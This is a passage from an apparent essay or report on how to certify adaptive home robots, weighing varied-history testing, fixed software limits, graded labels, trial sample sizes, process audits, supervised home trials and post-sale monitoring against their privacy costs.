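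A certifier can still test whether learning changes behavior that should stay fixed. Before the hallway test, the certifier could give several copies of the robot different histories. One would live with people who always tell it to hurry, another with someone who never corrects it, and a third with a teenager who rewards it for startling visitors. All would then face the same encounters. They could differ in how much they talk or how far away they wait, but none should trap anyone, ignore a request to stop or fail to warn someone about a smoking pan.

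No tester can try every possible history of experiences that an adaptive robot might learn from. Engineers can build some limits, such as a maximum speed near people, into separate software that learning cannot change, and they can check those limits directly. A limit on rudeness is much harder to build in. A certificate for an adaptive robot should therefore state which limits the tester checked and how long the robot had spent adapting, without promising that the robot will always behave as it did during the test.

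### Alternatives to a single verdict

A certifier could set a minimum that every robot must meet, then grade the robots that pass. *ROBOGATE* requires a robot to meet all five of its thresholds, including no collisions, and also gives it a score from 0 to 100. The best argument for this approach is that the minimum protects people from the worst robots while the grade rewards manufacturers for exceeding it. For example, a family with a narrow hallway could pay more for a robot with a higher grade.

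Reliable grades require many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that about 100 real trials are needed to measure a success rate to within 10 percentage points in the worst case. With only 20 trials of each robot, there would still be more than a one-in-ten chance that a robot leading by 18 points was really the worse one. A label with many narrow grades would therefore imply more precision than the test had. Labels also help buyers more than visitors, who have no say in which robot the household chooses.

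Certifying the developer's process would cover updates that no laboratory has tested. Francis and colleagues describe a cycle in which problems found in the field become laboratory scenarios that guide further development. An auditor could pick ten complaints about blocked hallways and check whether the manufacturer had reproduced each one, fixed it and added it to later tests. This is the strongest option for software that changes every month. But it can't replace testing the robot itself around people, because a company can keep excellent records and still sell a robot that crowds them. The paperwork would also burden small manufacturers most.

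A supervised trial period would test the robot in real homes, with time for residents to get used to it. At 40 passes a day, one home would produce 1,200 in a month, far more than the published studies did. If a problem affects 5 per cent of homes, a trial in 59 homes would also have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The drawback is the supervision. When Shiba and colleagues tested their delivery robot, an operator watched it from the same room throughout. Few families would accept that for a month, and those who did might behave differently with a stranger present. Remote supervision would need cameras or other sensors in the home. The volunteers would also bear the risk of the faults the trial was meant to find.

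Of these approaches, only monitoring after sale can find very rare faults. If 10,000 robots each pass people 40 times a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 passes would appear about four times daily. Drugs also need monitoring after sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, explains that the absence of a side effect in trials does not show that the drug can't cause it. It also describes official guidance against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Complaints about robots would be at least as hard to convert into a rate, since most people probably wouldn't report a robot for interrupting a phone call.

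Automatic records would be more complete, but they would reduce residents' privacy. The IEEE study group warns that constant sensing and network connections make humanoids potential surveillance tools. Someone with a log of every close pass could work out who was at home, when they slept and how well they walked. The robot could instead process the recordings itself and send only weekly counts, such as how often someone told it to move away or muted it. Those counts would omit any encounter that its sensors missed, and households that agreed to share them might not be typical. Visitors would also need protection, because the owner's consent does not cover them.
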